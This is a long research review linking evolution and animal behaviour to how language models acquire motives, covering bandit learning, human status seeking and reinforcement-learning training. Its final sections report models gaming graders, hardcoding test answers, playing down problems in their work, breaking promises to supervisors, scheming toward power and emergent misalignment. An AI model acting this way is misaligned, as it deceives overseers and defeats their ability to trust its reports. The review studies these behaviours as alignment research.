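The chance to learn also led the flies to evolve a stronger unlearned preference for pineapple and a weaker one for orange, and Mery and Kawecki could not establish why. The later results come from fewer populations than planned, because an insecticide accident wiped out 14 of the 39 at generation 27. Still, the experiment shows that a response with a constant advantage does not necessarily become innate, at least within a few dozen generations.

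### Hard-coding what takes too long to learn

Evolution can also fix a response to something that varies a great deal, if finding out isn't worth the effort. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) shows this with a two-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, or arms, and receives the chosen arm's reward.

One arm always pays 0. The other has an average payoff $\mu$ that is fixed for the agent's whole life but differs between lives, and each pull adds some noise:

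$$\mu \sim \text{Gaussian}(-1,\sigma_p^2), \qquad r \sim \text{Gaussian}(\mu,\sigma_l^2)$$

Here $r$ is the payoff from one pull. The spread between lives, $\sigma_p$, measures how much the agents' worlds differ. The noise within a life, $\sigma_l$, measures how hard it is for an agent to learn which world it is in. The uncertain arm's average payoff across all lives is −1, so an agent that knows nothing about its own world should choose the safe arm.

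Suppose the agent lives for $T$ pulls. It tries the uncertain arm $n$ times, forms an estimate $\hat\mu$ of the arm's average payoff, and then sticks with whichever arm looks better. Its expected total is

$$-n + (T-n)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mu\; p(\hat\mu > 0)\big]$$

The first term is the average loss from the trials, 1 per trial. The second is what the agent gains over the rest of its life by sometimes switching to the uncertain arm. An agent that never tries the arm gets 0, so learning is worthwhile only if some value of $n$ gives a positive total.

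Without noise, one pull is enough to reveal $\mu$, and the formula gives the shortest life in which that pull pays for itself.

| Spread between lives, $\sigma_p$ | Lives in which the uncertain arm is better | Shortest life in which one trial pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 237 pulls |
| 1 | 15.9% | 14 pulls |
| 2 | 30.9% | 4 pulls |

This agrees with Stephens's principle. When lives hardly differ, the agent should have a fixed habit, and as they differ more, learning becomes worthwhile even in shorter lives.

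When noise of $\sigma_l = 10$ is added to the most variable case, $\sigma_p = 2$, the best plan changes abruptly with lifetime. In a life of 108 pulls, it is best never to try the uncertain arm, but in a life of 109 pulls, it is best to try it eight times. A little exploration is not best at any lifetime, because one or two noisy pulls sacrifice some reward but reveal almost nothing. In the life of 109 pulls, two trials would reduce total reward by about 1.2 on average, while eight would increase it slightly. Lange and Sprekeler found a sharp border like this between learning and not learning across the whole range of conditions they examined, and it moved in favour of learning as lives grew longer.

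Averaged over all lives, the agent would lose more reward by learning through trial and error than it would gain from the knowledge. It still gives up a lot by not learning. With this spread, the uncertain arm is better in almost a third of lives, and in those it yields about 1.28 per pull on average. An agent that already knew it was in such a life would collect about 128 more over 100 pulls than one that always played safe.

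Lange and Sprekeler then checked whether training would produce the same behaviour. They trained neural networks that had a memory and received their last action, their last payoff and the time as inputs. Gradient descent played the role of evolution, adjusting the weights over many simulated lives. The weights stayed fixed within each life, so a network could learn only through changes in its internal activity.

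The trained networks followed the theory closely. When learning was worthwhile, they tried the uncertain arm and settled on the better one. Otherwise, they always chose the safe arm, even in lives where the uncertain arm was better. Near the border between these conditions, though, training could produce either strategy. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks under conditions where learning was slightly better in theory. Some learned within their lives and others never tried the uncertain arm, although only their random starting points differed.

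The same trade-off appeared in a small maze with three rewards. The smallest reward was always in the same place, a medium one could be in any of five places, and the largest could be in any of eleven. Agents trained for short lives walked straight to the small reward every time. With longer lives, agents first learned to search for the medium reward and then for the large one. The maze and the rewards were the same in all cases, so the length of life alone determined whether agents developed a fixed routine or a search. When agents trained for short lives were given longer ones, they did worse than agents trained for the longer lives.

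In Kozielska and Weissing's simulations, learning also evolved less often when animals lived for 50 steps instead of 500, especially where changes were slow or small enough for inherited behaviour to keep up reasonably well. A possible real example is the fruit fly's unlearned preference for laying eggs on fruit that contains limonene, a substance in citrus. Versace and Vallortigara say this helps protect the eggs from parasitic wasps, and suggest that learning by trial and error may do short-lived species more harm than good. We can't tell from the preference alone whether citrus was always the best choice or whether flies had no time to find out.

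An innate trait is therefore weak evidence that the conditions behind it were constant. Someone who studied Lange and Sprekeler's safe-playing networks might conclude that the uncertain arm had always been bad, when it could have been the better choice in nearly a third of their lifetimes. Similarly, an inborn human drive for status would not show that seeking status was advantageous in every ancestral group.

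### Variation turns shared parts into separate ones

The inherited traits discussed so far have each been a single preference or habit. Most traits depend on many interacting genes, and changes in the environment can affect both how those genes work together and what they do. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) studied this in *Facilitated Variation* by evolving simulated logic circuits.

Each circuit had four inputs, $x$, $y$, $w$ and $z$, each either true or false, and one output. A string of digits, serving as the circuit's genome, described how its simple logic gates connected. Selection favoured circuits that gave the right output for more of the sixteen possible inputs. One goal was

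$$(x \text{ XOR } y)\ \text{OR}\ (w \text{ XOR } z)$$

XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the whole expression is true if either pair contains a mismatch. Some populations pursued this goal throughout. For others, the goal switched every 20 generations between this one and close relatives, such as

$$(x \text{ EQ } y)\ \text{OR}\ (w \text{ XOR } z)$$

where EQ is true when its inputs are the same. This change reverses the correct output for eight of the sixteen inputs, but the task keeps its overall structure. It still consists of two comparisons and a final step that combines them.

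Within a few thousand generations, the populations with switching goals could adapt to each switch often in a single generation and usually with only one or two mutations. Circuits that had evolved under one fixed goal needed about a dozen times as many generations and around five times as many mutations to reach a new goal.

The circuits also differed in structure. Those from the switching populations had a separate part for each comparison and another for the final step. A few positions in their genomes acted as switches, so one mutation could turn an XOR part into an EQ part and leave the rest intact. Circuits from the fixed-goal populations produced the right outputs but were not divided in this way.

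A population can meet a constant requirement without evolving a separate part for it. In the fixed-goal populations, the two XOR comparisons were part of the task in every generation, yet no separate XOR part evolved. A circuit could satisfy the goal with gates that mixed the two comparisons, and selection never penalized this. Separate parts evolved only when one comparison could change while the other stayed the same. Similarly, the data for the small model of rivals at the start contained no cases without rivals.

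Parter and colleagues then tested the circuits on goals new to both groups by putting equal numbers from each group into one population. When the new goal combined familiar parts in a new way, descendants of the switching circuits took over in about 75% of runs. When it contained one unfamiliar part, they took over in about 70%. With goals chosen at random, the two groups were equally likely to take over. Evolving under changing goals therefore helped only with new goals that had the same structure as the old ones.

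The type of change also mattered. When the goal switched between two randomly chosen ones, the circuits usually failed to evolve a good solution that could adapt quickly to both. Sometimes two unrelated goals had solutions only a few mutations apart, and the circuits evolved to jump between them. But these circuits had in effect memorized two answers, and they generally adapted very poorly to a third goal.

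One drawback of the adaptable circuits was that they usually contained more gates than the best circuits for a single goal. When Parter and colleagues stopped switching the goal and added even slight selection for smaller circuits, adaptability fell sharply within a few tens of generations. The circuits had already mastered the final goal, so the loss came from ending the variation, not from facing a new goal.

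The team repeated the main tests on simulated RNA molecules, which had to fold into shapes made of several loops. Molecules whose required shapes had changed in the past again adapted faster to new combinations of familiar loops, but had no clear advantage when one loop was unfamiliar. The benefit was smaller overall, perhaps because any molecule that folds into the right shape is already divided into loops, while a circuit can give the right answers without separate parts.

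### When evolution memorizes

A student who memorizes the answers to past exams may do well on those exams and badly on a new one. In machine learning, this is called overfitting. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) argue in *How evolution learns to generalise* that evolution can fail in the same way and that the remedies are similar.

In one study, researchers simulated networks of genes that turn one another up or down as an embryo develops. The adult resembled an insect with four features, such as antennae and hindwings, each of which could take two forms. They chose eight combinations of these features as a family of possible targets and let populations evolve towards only three of them, one at a time. They then gave the evolved networks random starting conditions and recorded which bodies developed. A network that had picked up the general pattern should have produced all eight.

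The result depended heavily on how long each target lasted.

| Generations between switches | Bodies the evolved network tended to produce |
|---|---|
| 2 | One that matched none of the three targets |
| 40,000 | The three targets, and less often three new members of the family |
| 2 million | The first two targets |
| 4 million | The first target only |

When the target switched every two generations, selection could not follow individual targets. It settled on a compromise body in which each feature took the form that most of the targets shared. This body did best on average but was not ideal in any environment. When switching was very slow, development became so specialised for the early targets that it couldn't adjust to later ones. Even intermediate rates produced networks biased towards the targets they had evolved on, and no switching rate produced the whole family of targets.

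In populations whose target switched every 20,000 generations, the evolved networks at first became better suited to both the three past targets and the other targets in the same family. With longer exposure, they kept improving on the past targets but became less able to produce the others. Selection could not favor that ability, since none of the other targets had yet appeared.

Kouvaris and colleagues then tried biological versions of the remedies machine-learning researchers use for overfitting. Adding random noise to the targets made them harder to match exactly, which improved the results slightly but only delayed the overfitting. Penalizing strong interactions between genes led to a similar improvement that lasted.

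The best remedy was to penalise every interaction, which favoured networks with fewer of them. Populations were still exposed to only three targets, but their networks came to produce all eight bodies, in the right proportions. With fewer interactions, development could no longer tie together features that had merely appeared together in the past, and the four features became independent. The penalty had to be moderate, because when it was too strong, the networks failed to capture even the three targets.

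The three targets shared the same features in all of these runs. Whether the networks encoded an average body, one particular target, or rules for building the whole family depended on the rate of change and the penalty on complexity. Knowing what ancestral environments shared would therefore not be enough to predict what evolution built in.

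## Whether human status seeking reflects a constant social structure

People have lived in deserts, rainforests and the Arctic, and almost always in groups. That history could have given humans a drive for status in two ways.

The variety of human habitats may have contributed to status seeking. No single food, tool or place was worth wanting everywhere, but respected people got help, food and mates in every habitat. Selection would then have favoured a general drive for status over narrower drives that suited one habitat. Alternatively, the variety of habitats may have mattered little. People always had rivals within their own group, so selection would have favoured a drive to outrank them even if humans had lived in only one habitat.

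If variety produced the human drive for status, training AI on more kinds of task could itself encourage a general motive, but if constant competition produced it, the variety of tasks would matter much less than what they reward.

| Case | If varied habitats produced the drive | If constant competition produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Solitary species in varied habitats | Other general motives, such as exploring or holding territory | No status drive, and no reason to expect other general motives |
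| Social species in narrow habitats | A weak status drive, or narrow drives for particular foods or mates | A strong status drive |
| Human societies with weak hierarchies | People seek status as long as it brings them some advantage | People remain rivals even where nobody gives orders |

Solitary species are a poor test because they have no group to grant them status and because the general motives in the table are hard to measure. Societies with weak hierarchies fit both explanations, though they are also a reason to question whether competition was constant. The best test is a social species with a narrow habitat.

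### Rank in other animals

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm (2000) notes in *Conflict and the Evolution of Social Control* that chickens have an inborn tendency to compete for rank, and that contests between pairs of birds produce a highly predictable hierarchy. Chimpanzees also have marked hierarchies, although they live in a far narrower range of habitats than humans do. So a species can evolve status rivalry without the variety of habitats that the first explanation requires.

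Living in groups isn't enough to produce a strong inborn tendency to dominate or submit, though, since squirrel monkeys are social and lack one. Boehm uses a biological definition in which a society is egalitarian if its leaders are not very dominant and rank has little effect on reproduction. This suggests that the tendency depends on whether higher rank helps an animal reproduce, and members of a species can be rivals even when it doesn't.

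For many male primates, rank pays very well. Von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men’s status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, analysed 53 associations between rank and mating success in species other than humans. The average was 0.80 on a rescaled measure called Fisher's Z, which is equivalent to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66. (The paper's abstract labels the 0.80 as an ordinary correlation, but the analysis used the rescaled measure.)

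### What people want when they want status

In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give someone who seems useful to them. They set four tests for a fundamental motive. Satisfying it should affect long-term well-being and health as well as passing moods, and it should drive many kinds of behaviour. It should not be a by-product of another motive, and it should appear across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

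The researchers considered the need to belong the most serious rival explanation. In studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people with more status in their own group had higher well-being, with an average standardized coefficient of 0.45. Self-reported status still predicted well-being after the researchers accounted for how accepted and liked people felt. In one study that followed business students into their first jobs after graduation, those who gained status in the move became happier and those who lost it became less happy.

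The widest evidence comes from a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries. Feeling respected was associated with higher well-being in every region, and it predicted long-term positive and negative feelings better than satisfying any other motive in the survey. But the survey asked only whether people felt treated with respect and felt proud of something. Everyone in a society could answer yes to both, whereas only half can rank above the middle. The survey is therefore better evidence that people everywhere want respect than that they want to outrank others.

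Studies of income come closer to measuring rank. In England, people who earned more than their neighbours in an area of about 5,000 people were more satisfied with their lives, and Danish and American studies had similar results. Losing a job also hurts more in places where most other people have one.

What earns status depends on what a group needs. Athletic ability earns status on a sports team but does little for an engineer's status. In one university research group in the 1950s, status depended mainly on technical skill and had nothing to do with income. This fits Eli Tyre's observation that the drive for status persists while its markers vary.

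However, Anderson and colleagues deliberately left dominance out of their review. They remark that few scholars, if any, believe people have a basic need to gain influence through fear. They also separate status from power, which rests on control of resources or the ability to punish. The human motive with the best evidence is therefore a desire for respect that others give freely, which is much narrower than influence-seeking.

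A universal motive does not have to be inborn. Anderson and colleagues point out that status brings attention, privileges and resources in every human society, and they would expect a widespread desire for it even without an evolutionary explanation. Every child grows up in a group where respected people get more of what they want, and so has a chance to learn that status is worth seeking.

### Whether status paid in every kind of society

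Both evolutionary explanations require that status helped people reproduce. Von Rueden and Jaeggi tested this for men by combining 288 statistical associations from 46 studies of 33 nonindustrial societies. The studies measured status by physical strength or size, hunting skill, wealth or political influence, and reproductive success by outcomes such as number of wives, births and surviving children.

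The average association was 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.31. If status and reproductive success both followed bell curves, about 56% of men with above-average status would also have above-average reproductive success. For the other primates, the figure would be about 73%. The primate data covered only mating success, but the human association was still lower on that measure, at 0.20 in societies with polygyny and 0.13 in monogamous ones.

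Von Rueden and Jaeggi expected that status might matter less among foragers, who tend to be more egalitarian. It didn't.

| How the society gets its food | Number of associations | Average association | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 64 | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.32 |
| Small-scale gardening | 108 | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| Farming with ploughs or draught animals | 101 | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.34 |
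| Herding | 15 | 0.29 | 0.10 to 0.44 |

How the studies measured status made no significant difference either. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* reports a similar pattern in 90 human populations, where inequality in the number of children people had depended little on how they got their food.

This is the best evidence in the human case for an invariant relation rather than a constant condition. Men competed in all these societies, and in each type of society higher-status men had more reproductive success on average.

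The relation varies a good deal around these averages, though. Yanomamö warriors in the Amazon had more surviving children than other men, but Waorani warriors, who lived in a similar way, did not. Among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, political influence went with reproductive success in some villages but not in others. The association between status and surviving children was also stronger in polygynous societies (0.30) than in monogamous ones (0.19). So the direction of the relation seems more stable than its size.

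Other explanations of the data are also possible, because strength and wealth can help a man raise children whether or not anyone admires him. The analysis also covers only men, although *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* describes status competition among Tsimane' women as less overt but equally important.

One forager study separates popularity from wealth. *Polygyny without wealth* reports that popularity in gift-giving games predicted polygyny among the BaYaka of Central Africa, who accumulate little property.

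### Foragers who suppress would-be leaders

The idea that competition was constant is harder to defend for nomadic foragers. Boehm describes their bands as uniformly egalitarian among adult men. When someone tries to dominate, the others put social pressure on him. If that fails, they may shun him, expel him, beat him or, in rare cases, kill him. They treat even the best hunters, shamans and leaders the band has chosen this way. Boehm believes human bands lived like this for tens of thousands of years.

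He doesn't think humans are naturally egalitarian in the way squirrel monkeys are. Humans, chimpanzees and bonobos all compete for status, so their common ancestor probably did too. Foragers have to watch constantly for bullies, which they wouldn't need to do if nobody wanted to dominate. When foragers settle in one place and stop caring about staying equal, hierarchy can return quickly. Even in mobile bands, men compete over women, and this is the usual cause of homicide.

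On this account, rivalry was constant even though hierarchy was not. The problem is that the rewards of rivalry still changed. Trying to dominate others was rewarded in the groups of an ape-like ancestor, but it could get a man killed in an egalitarian band.

A small disadvantage would have been enough to matter. Suppose half of a population carries a gene variant for domineering behaviour, and its carriers leave 1% fewer children than everyone else. In the simple model of selection, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers shrinks by 1% in every generation. After 1,000 generations, or about 25,000 years, it has fallen to

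$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

and only about one person in 23,000 still carries the variant. Real traits depend on many genes and new mutations keep appearing, so the decline would be slower and less complete. But if bands punished dominance for so long, its survival needs explaining.

One answer is that bands punished behaviour rather than desire. A man who wanted to dominate but held back when others objected would have lost little, and he could have taken his chance if the band's solidarity weakened. Boehm describes the human dispositions to dominate and submit as flexible. Another is that many ancestral societies were not egalitarian.

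### How varied ancestral societies may have been

In *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, Singh and Glowacki (2022) defend that second answer, arguing that human societies between about 129,000 and 11,500 years ago ranged from small, mobile, egalitarian bands to large settled communities with inherited rank.

They doubt that recent foragers are a good guide to the past, because farmers and states took over many of the richest environments and changed the lives of the foragers who remained. The Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa, a standard example of egalitarian foragers, appear to have had hereditary leaders before herders and state-backed headmen took control of their land in the 1920s.

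Foragers in places with dense and reliable food, such as good fishing grounds, often built different societies. The Calusa of Florida lived mainly on fish and other aquatic food. In the 1500s, a hereditary ruler governed their 50 to 60 villages and collected tribute. Singh and Glowacki list settled or partly settled foragers in 34 regions and record marked inequality in 17 of them.

Such societies could have shaped human evolution even if they covered little land. Singh and Glowacki imagine 500 equal patches of territory. In 499, people live as sparsely as the Ju/'hoansi, at up to 16 per 100 square kilometres. The last is as crowded as the densest forager settlements in New Guinea, at 2,500 per 100 square kilometres. That single patch would hold about a quarter of the total population.

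The evidence from the period itself is the weak point. Of the 34 examples, 29 fall entirely within the last 11,700 years. Singh and Glowacki also list 27 African sites from about 130,000 to 40,000 years ago where people used dense, reliable food sources. Such conditions favour hierarchy among recent foragers, but they don't show that hierarchy existed at these sites. Lavish burials in Europe are more direct signs of rank, but most are less than 35,000 years old and archaeologists dispute what they mean. Some evidence may be underwater, because the sea was about 120 metres lower at the height of the last ice age and has since flooded many old coastlines.

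Other researchers are closer to Boehm's view. *The economics of early inequality* describes broad agreement that almost everyone lived in small mobile bands 15,000 years ago, and attributes their equality partly to limited storage and widely available weapons. *Toward an evolutionary ecology of (in)equality* reports that archaeological signs of institutionalized inequality are rare before the last 11,000 years, but says there may have been earlier episodes that didn't last. *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups* finds that mobile foragers on different continents organize their camps in remarkably similar ways, but notes that such groups don't represent all past foragers.

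Some of these positions may be compatible. In *Farewell to the 'childhood of man'*, Wengrow and Graeber propose that Ice Age foragers deliberately alternated between hierarchical and egalitarian arrangements in highly seasonal environments. If so, one person could have lived under both.

### What stayed constant if hierarchy varied

The form of competition seems to have depended partly on habitat, whereas the second explanation treats competition as fixed while habitat varies. Dense, predictable food favours settled groups with ranks. Unpredictable food favours equality, according to comparative data in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, because strong norms of sharing protect people against bad luck.

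Singh and Glowacki think a drive for dominance could survive if hierarchical societies were common enough, and that selection would have favoured flexible ways of pursuing it. This view fits neither of the original explanations.

Suppose that dominating others raises a person's number of surviving children by 8% in hierarchical societies, where a quarter of people live, and lowers it by 4% in egalitarian ones. For someone who always tries to dominate, the average effect is

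$$0.25 \times 8\% - 0.75 \times 4\% = -1\%$$

so selection works against an unconditional drive. Someone who dominates only in hierarchical societies gains 2% on average, minus the cost of finding out which kind of society it is. If that costs 1%, the flexible drive spreads. In this example the drive owes its form to variation in social structure, and people with it would stop trying to dominate where it didn't pay.

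Even if hierarchy varied, the narrower benefit of being someone others wanted to keep close may have been constant, since it probably helped people in most human societies. Von Rueden and Jaeggi point out that people depend on one another for food and for raising children, which makes strong, skilled or generous companions valuable. Even in an egalitarian band, the best hunters attract allies, sharing partners and more productive wives, although they can't give orders. A drive that evolved because of this benefit would push people to earn esteem, often by being useful, and would only sometimes lead them to seek control.

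### One drive or several

Tyre's case for a single drive relies on a contrast with sexual attraction. Heterosexual men respond to visible signs of health and fertility, and learning that an attractive woman is infertile doesn't make her less attractive to them. Men apparently evolved a response to the signs, not a desire for fertility itself. Tyre sees no such list of signs for status. People even compete for reputation on internet forums, where they never see one another's faces. Tyre infers that the brain learns an abstract concept of status from the local culture, and that evolution somehow connected this concept to planning.

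Tyre later called the original post badly written and narrowed its claim. The revised claim is that evolution can sometimes turn an abstract concept into a long-term goal, which doesn't show that aligning an AI system would be easy.

Steven Byrnes doubts that the brain needs a concept of status. He thinks evolution built in simpler drives, which he loosely describes as wanting to feel liked or admired and wanting to feel feared. People then learn what produces those feelings where they live. A boy might want to sit with the popular children at lunch and dream of becoming a film star without his mind linking the two wishes. An older part of the brain could mark each imagined future as desirable, and he could make careful plans for both. Similarly, someone in a culture with no general concept of eating could still plan meals of meat and meals of vegetables.

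Tyre replied that people pursue prestige in so many forms that an underlying concept seems likely. But this isn't evidence against Byrnes's view, because a learned search for admiration would also take many forms.

The data on well-being don't settle the matter either. Anderson and colleagues' results count against the view that people want status only as a way to belong. But their definition of status includes admiration, so people who wanted only to feel admired would produce much the same results. Their review also excluded dominance, so it can't test whether people want others to fear them as well.

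Some evidence suggests that dominance and prestige are distinct. Among Tsimane' men, both are associated with more children within marriage and more extramarital affairs. But only prestige is associated with fewer deaths among a man's children and with marrying a woman who starts having children earlier. These different benefits could have led natural selection to shape two separate drives.

The flattering digital friends that Byrnes mentions might help distinguish his view from Tyre's. If Byrnes is right, users who found the flattery satisfying might put less effort into impressing other people. If people instead want status itself, praise from a program whose opinion nobody respects should do little to satisfy them.

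A vague definition of status makes any such test harder to interpret. If a man spends the evening with friends, an observer can say he is improving his position among them, and if he works late, that he wants a promotion. Because status seeking defined this loosely could explain either choice afterwards, it can't be used to predict which one he will make.

Others discussing Tyre's post suggest that status is a stand-in for empowerment, meaning influence over the future. That would make humans a closer model for influence-seeking AI. But people could then learn to seek status because it is useful, so their status seeking would no longer be evidence that evolution encoded competition within groups.

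### How far one species can separate the explanations

Human ancestors had both varied habitats and rivals within their groups, so human history alone can't show which produced the drive for status. The data from the small model in which rivals were always present had the same gap.

Other species provide some of the missing evidence. Chickens and chimpanzees compete for rank even though they live in a narrower range of habitats than humans do, which favours the second explanation for why a status drive exists. This evidence is weaker than the number of species suggests, because humans, chimpanzees and bonobos probably inherited their rivalry from the same ancestor and are therefore closer to one independent case than to three.

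Varied environments might still explain why the human drive for status is so flexible. Tsimane' men can gain prestige through hunting and public speaking, and also through newer skills such as dealing with markets and town life. No other animal is known to attach status to such a wide and changing set of achievements. That flexibility could have come from varied habitats, from varied societies or from a general ability to learn that evolved for other reasons. It would be useful to compare closely related social species, one confined to a single habitat and the other spread across many, to see which more readily learns a new way to gain rank.

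## Which motives language models learn from many kinds of task

Researchers can retrain a language model with a different reward and compare the results, whereas they can't rerun human evolution without rivals. In pretraining, a model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and using reinforcement learning on many kinds of task. The argument about influence mainly concerns this later stage, where a motive could grow stronger because it increases reward across many tasks.

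### Goals that correlate with reward

Ngo and colleagues use the heuristic that, all else equal, a policy is more likely to learn a goal that correlates more consistently with reward. They give three reasons why an unwanted goal might correlate more consistently with reward.

Developers may reward the wrong thing in the same way across many tasks. If human raters often hold false beliefs and reward answers that agree with them, a model may learn to be convincing rather than truthful. A goal may also concern the process that delivers reward, such as the number a supervisor records. Raising that number brings reward on any task, even if the developers have made no mistake about what to reward. Finally, something in the tasks may happen to correlate with reward. Many real-world tasks require resources, so training could keep reinforcing acquiring them until it became a goal.

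Ngo and colleagues compare this last case to people's desire for social approval, which correlated with reproductive success in ancestral environments. They expect a wider range of tasks to break many such correlations, though some might remain. They also point out that a goal can extend beyond the conditions that produced it. People evolved to seek approval from those around them, but some now seek it from millions of strangers or from future generations.

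The condition "all else equal" excludes many cases. In the experiments on simplicity bias, networks ignored perfectly reliable features and used an easier one. In many tasks, additional resources also stop increasing reward beyond some point. A coding agent needs some computing time, but once its program works, more time doesn't raise its score.

### Motives that get themselves selected

Alex Mallen's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains the same idea in terms of cause and effect. Many computations inside an AI, called cognitive patterns, influence its actions. When reinforcement learning rewards an action, it strengthens the patterns that led to it. A motive is a pattern that favours whichever actions it "believes" will bring about a certain result. Mallen's central claim is that a motive gains influence over the AI to the extent that the behaviour it causes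 gets the motive selected.

Mallen's example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Some of the tests are wrong, so an agent that only wants to write correct code loses points on them. An agent with any of three kinds of motive could earn every point.

| Kind of motive | What the AI pursues | Why it earns high reward | Likely behaviour after training |
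|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Reward, or something else that closely causes its selection | Reward is the goal or leads to it | Doing whatever seems to be rewarded at the time |
| Scheming | A distant goal that it can reach only if it stays in use | Reward keeps it in use | Seeking long-term power |
| A mixture of narrow motives | Passing correct tests, passing wrong tests and pleasing the reward model | Together, the motives cover every source of reward | Anything from the same habits as before to seeking power, depending on the mixture |

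Influence-seeking could appear in any row. A schemer seeks power as a means. A fitness-seeker might want its own motive to keep controlling the AI's behaviour, even if that reduced its reward. But a desire to gather resources in coding tasks fits most naturally in a mixture of motives. Mallen notes that an agent with only this desire can't earn the maximum reward, because it needs some other motive to write the program as well as collect computing time.

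Training on new kinds of task strengthens general motives more than narrow ones. Suppose an agent has separate habits for unit tests, essays and spreadsheets, and then has to draft a contract. None of its habits fits, but it may know enough about training to guess what will score well. If its best attempts come from trying to score well, training strengthens that motive. The next unfamiliar task strengthens it again, while only spreadsheet tasks strengthen the spreadsheet habit. Mallen compares this to how language models learn general patterns of text instead of memorizing every passage.

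*Physics of RL* turns this reasoning into a simulation. In each attempt at a task, an agent either reasons about reward or goes straight to the task. Both approaches improve with practice, and progress on one task carries over to similar ones. Adding more varied tasks eventually made reward-seeking dominate, even when it was very rare at the start. This happened only if reward-seeking gave an advantage in skill on average and carried over between tasks at least as well as the direct skills did. The post calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at a task directly does nothing to help an agent that reasons about reward, so the result is mainly useful for identifying what researchers would have to measure.

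Mallen also suggests that training might never produce a general motive, because developers may use only a handful of reward functions, such as one fixed reward model and some test cases. An agent could then earn the maximum reward with one narrow motive for each reward function, however many subjects the tasks covered. Mallen considers it highly plausible that incentives in training vary this little.

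The toy model with fifty tasks can show how much this matters. Suppose that $M$ graders divide the tasks equally, and that each grader's own feature, present in all the tasks it scores, replaces the tasks' private features. The shared feature, of strength $s$, again appears everywhere. Gradient descent from zero now gives the shared feature this part of the output:

$$\frac{Ms^2}{1+Ms^2}$$

The shared feature's contribution now depends on the number of graders, not the number of tasks. With $s = 0.1$ and 1,000 tasks, the shared feature contributes 91% of the output if every task has its own grader, but only 3% if three graders score them all. Fewer graders are needed when the shared feature is stronger. With $s = 1$, three are enough to bring its contribution to 75%.

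Selection is not the only influence on a model's motives. Models keep many habits from pretraining, and many models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying tricks that would have raised their reward. A single general motive may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of narrow ones, but narrow habits are faster to use. Redwood Research adds that training never exercises a schemer's reasoning that it should seek reward only while this serves its real goal. That reasoning might gradually disappear, leaving a plain fitness-seeker.

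Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Mallen, 2026) describes how current models hardcode answers to tests and play down problems in their work. Mallen thinks this pattern is still somewhat incoherent but looks increasingly like fitness-seeking. Many fitness-seekers would have limited ambitions. For example, a model that cares only about its score on the current task has no direct reason to want control over what happens next year, so evidence of reward-seeking is only indirect evidence of influence-seeking.

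### What stays the same from task to task

Almost all of a language model's training tasks share four features, none of which requires the model to have a rival. Something grades the model's work, and there is usually a request to satisfy. Developers train the model to answer as the same assistant, with a fairly stable persona. The model also brings habits and knowledge from pretraining to every task.

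Of the four, pleasing the grader comes closest to an invariant relation, because it raises reward in every task by definition. This makes reward-seeking harder to train away than the CoinRun agents' habit of running past the coin, which lowered their reward once the coin moved. A model that correctly anticipates what the grader will reward never loses reward in this way, so adding tasks doesn't distinguish it from a model motivated to do what its developers intended.

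In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users' by changing what it believes each of them prefers. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents described what each party liked but never how AI models behaved, so that the model had no behaviour to imitate. If the copies then wrote code in different styles, the style each one used showed whose preference the model followed. The researchers checked the method on short coding tasks, using models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party each time.

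They then applied it to checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and company leaders.

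Another test used honesty instead of coding style. The model had made a promise to a supervisor and could complete its task only by breaking that promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

A fixed habit would not have changed with the documents. The late checkpoint chose its actions partly according to what it believed would earn approval, which is close to Ngo and colleagues' definition of a goal. This is much better evidence of a goal than an agent that keeps collecting keys. But the test can't show whether a model values approval in itself or uses it to protect some other aim. The rise also varied between evaluations, all of which were coding or coding-related tasks.

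Højmark and colleagues also describe Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has different internal representations for environments that are easy to cheat in and those that are hard to cheat in. This difference grew over training. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the model relied on this representation as well as encoding it.

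### How far cheating spreads

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. A model that has learned a general motive from hacking one kind of task should look for flaws in other kinds too, while a model that has learned only a set of tricks should cheat mainly where those tricks apply.

Early evidence suggested a broad effect. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on conversations in which an assistant gamed simple tasks, many of them unrelated to computers. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) reports that these models went on to hack unfamiliar and more realistic tasks, sometimes more egregiously than in training. Only some of the models also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to scores.

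That wider change is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026), although nothing in training had rewarded any of this.

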